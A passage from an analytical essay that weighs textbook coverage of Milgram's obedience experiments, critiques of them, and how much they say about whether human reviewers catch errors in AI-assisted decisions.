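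The omitted criticism was substantial. Perry had reported that about 600 participants left the laboratory without knowing that the learner was unharmed, and that most didn't get the full story until Milgram wrote to them almost a year later. She had also found that the experimenter prodded one woman 26 times. Only one of the ten textbooks described what participants learned afterwards, and it wrongly claimed that Milgram had fully informed all of them.

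Timing explains part of this. Perry's book came out in the United States in 2013, too late for all but three of the ten textbooks. But nine of them could have included a critical paper from 2011, and according to The Psychologist, only two mentioned the long-standing doubts about realism. Lack of space can't be the reason, because general psychology textbooks gave Milgram about half as much space, yet two of the three that were recent enough to cite Perry did so.

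Griggs and Whitehead favour an explanation from a 1998 study by Stam and colleagues, who argued that social psychology textbooks preserve the field's knowledge. Authors repeat a shared core of famous studies, and criticism of one can look like criticism of the whole field. This would explain why general textbooks did better, since social psychologists don't write most of them. But three general textbooks is a very small sample, and authors may reuse old chapters in new editions just because rewriting them takes time.

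The field had also discussed many of the problems before and then set them aside. *The second wave of critical engagement with Stanley Milgram's 'obedience to authority'* (2022) describes a first wave of criticism from 1964 to the mid-1980s, followed by about twenty years of "consensus and canonization" and a second wave since then.

Textbooks may have improved since 2015. *Psychology textbooks still misrepresent famous experiments and controversial debates* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a comparison of 16 general textbooks from 2018 with 18 from 2023. Coverage of some topics became more accurate, coverage of others became more biased, and many publishers dropped difficult topics. However, Dolan doesn't list Milgram among the topics, and only two professors did the ratings.

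In *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Jan-Erik Lönnqvist, a psychologist at the University of Helsinki, argues that social psychology favours findings that make people look obedient, cruel or biased.

One reason is competition for attention. Lönnqvist cites randomised tests in which adding negative words to headlines got more clicks, and a study of 49 journals whose editors were more likely to accept novel papers. He also cites evidence that studies which later fail to replicate attract more citations than those that replicate. This is good evidence that drama and novelty spread, but less direct evidence that gloomy views of human nature do, because a surprising result about kindness would also be novel. Milgram's own papers also fit this explanation less easily, since by Lönnqvist's account journal editors criticised the early versions as a mere "demonstration" without a theory.

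The other reason is that institutions can do more with some findings than with others. If people are obedient or prejudiced, someone has to train, supervise and correct them, which gives psychologists authority and work. Findings that people cooperate well don't create the same demand. Lönnqvist calls this part of his argument "interpretive rather than directly demonstrated". His best example is training against unconscious bias, which organisations kept buying after researchers had cast doubt on the science behind it. One example isn't enough to establish that institutional demand also kept Milgram in the textbooks.

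Lönnqvist also counted pages in three introductory textbooks. Chapters on topics such as conformity, prejudice and aggression took up about four times as much space as chapters on helping and cooperation. He attributes the difference to incentives rather than the quality of the evidence, but page counts can't show that. Medical textbooks, for example, have far more pages on disease than on health because doctors need to know about disease. At least three quarters of each psychology book fell into neither group.

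Milgram's results could still be true. But if Lönnqvist is right about attention, an experiment's fame is very weak evidence of its quality, and writers shouldn't treat 60 years of citations as confirmation.

### The case for continuing to cite Milgram

Defenders of Milgram can point out that people keep getting similar results. In their Scientific American essay, Doris and his co-authors say that Milgram closely replicated his standard version at least three times, and they count 20 other replications around the world, some much closer to the original than others. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the original result was a fluke.

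But replications mostly make a finding more likely to be sound, and the analyst's larger doubt was about relevance. Even if they made her certain that the obedience experiment was sound, there would still be only a 30 percent chance that it was relevant to her reviewers. The effective ratio would rise from 1.3 to 1.6 and the probability from 0.36 to 0.41, whereas the direct trial alone raised the probability to 0.55.

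*On Milgram Experiments*, the blog post responding to the essay, makes the same objection about politics. Doris and his co-authors defend Milgram against the charge that participants didn't believe in the shocks, then draw lessons about authoritarian rule. The post replies that nearly all of these experiments involved a scientist in what participants knew was an experiment. People under authoritarian governments often comply because they think they must to survive or get by, a fear Milgram's participants didn't have. The post suggests that, if anything, the experiments reveal a danger in assuming that experts know what they are doing. That reading would make the experiments more relevant to AI than to authoritarian rule, but they would then be evidence about deference, which researchers have since measured directly with AI.

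A second defence is that we should be careful even if the evidence is weak, because the harm could be enormous if human oversight of a powerful AI system failed. This is a good reason to act on a low probability, but it doesn't make the probability higher. Suppose a second reviewer would cost the city $50,000 a year and save $1 million in wrongful refusals if the existing reviewers accept most wrong decisions. Hiring one is worthwhile if the probability that they do is above 5 percent. The city should therefore hire one whether it puts that probability at 30 percent without Milgram or 36 percent with it, so the experiments don't affect the decision.

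High stakes also make it more important to choose the right precaution. If the first reviewer misses errors because they are hard to see, the second may miss them too, and the money would be better spent on a tool that exposes them. With stakes this high, the city can easily justify paying for a trial to find out whether a second reviewer catches those errors.

Vivid cases may also get people to plan for dangers they would otherwise dismiss. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Contentious Classics*, the psychologist Carol Tavris discusses how to teach famous but flawed studies. According to *Milgram's Obedience Study* (Griggs, 2016), she thinks students are as eager as ever to reject unflattering portraits of humanity, and that teachers need new ways to persuade students that the findings apply to them. Few people imagine that they would go on to the last switch on Milgram's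 shock generator, so a story that makes them less sure of themselves could be useful.

The Milgram story probably does make some people think harder about what they would do. But the Scientific American essay gives no evidence that people who learn about Milgram plan better, and a vivid case mostly prompts people to plan for that case. A manager with Milgram in mind might train her staff to speak up, when the real problem is that they haven't noticed anything wrong. The experiment with heart sounds, in which few of the doctors and students mentioned that the AI system was getting worse, would make a better warning because it is also unsettling and prepares people for the problem of failing to notice.

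### Treating criticism as refutation

The criticisms don't make Milgram's work worthless, though some readers conclude that they do. Watters, for example, calls it "roundly discredited". But Künstler, Zielinska and Ludwig (2024), in *Revisiting Stanley Milgram’s Experiment*, write that it remains an open question whether psychology's replication crisis extends to experiments on authority. Even Lönnqvist doesn't dismiss Milgram's experiments altogether.

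Competition for attention helped make Milgram famous, and it can also help his critics. A 2017 post on the economics site Econlib argues that failed replications get one-sided publicity because debunking is more exciting than confirmation. But the post reads too much into Burger's replication, taking it as a sign that Milgram was right and that the typical person is "ready and willing" to do great evil, although Burger stopped every session at 150 volts.

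New interpretations can come to be accepted as fact too. Griggs fairly criticizes textbooks for presenting Milgram's work as uncontroversial. But he also writes that the experiments seem to show that orders from an authority lead to disobedience, and the evidence on the prods doesn't support a claim that strong.

FORRT's open textbook chapter on obedience shows that textbooks can teach the criticisms. But it misreports the analysis by Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, stating that changes to the apparent legitimacy of the science had the strongest effect on obedience. In that analysis, clear direction from the experimenter mattered most.

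In the argument about AI, giving Milgram no weight would be a fairly small error, because the analyst would stay at 0.30 instead of moving to 0.36. It would be a bigger error to take the criticisms as evidence that people reliably resist authority and that human oversight is therefore safe. If Milgram's participants doubted the shocks, we still learn nothing from that about how many wrong decisions the city's reviewers catch.
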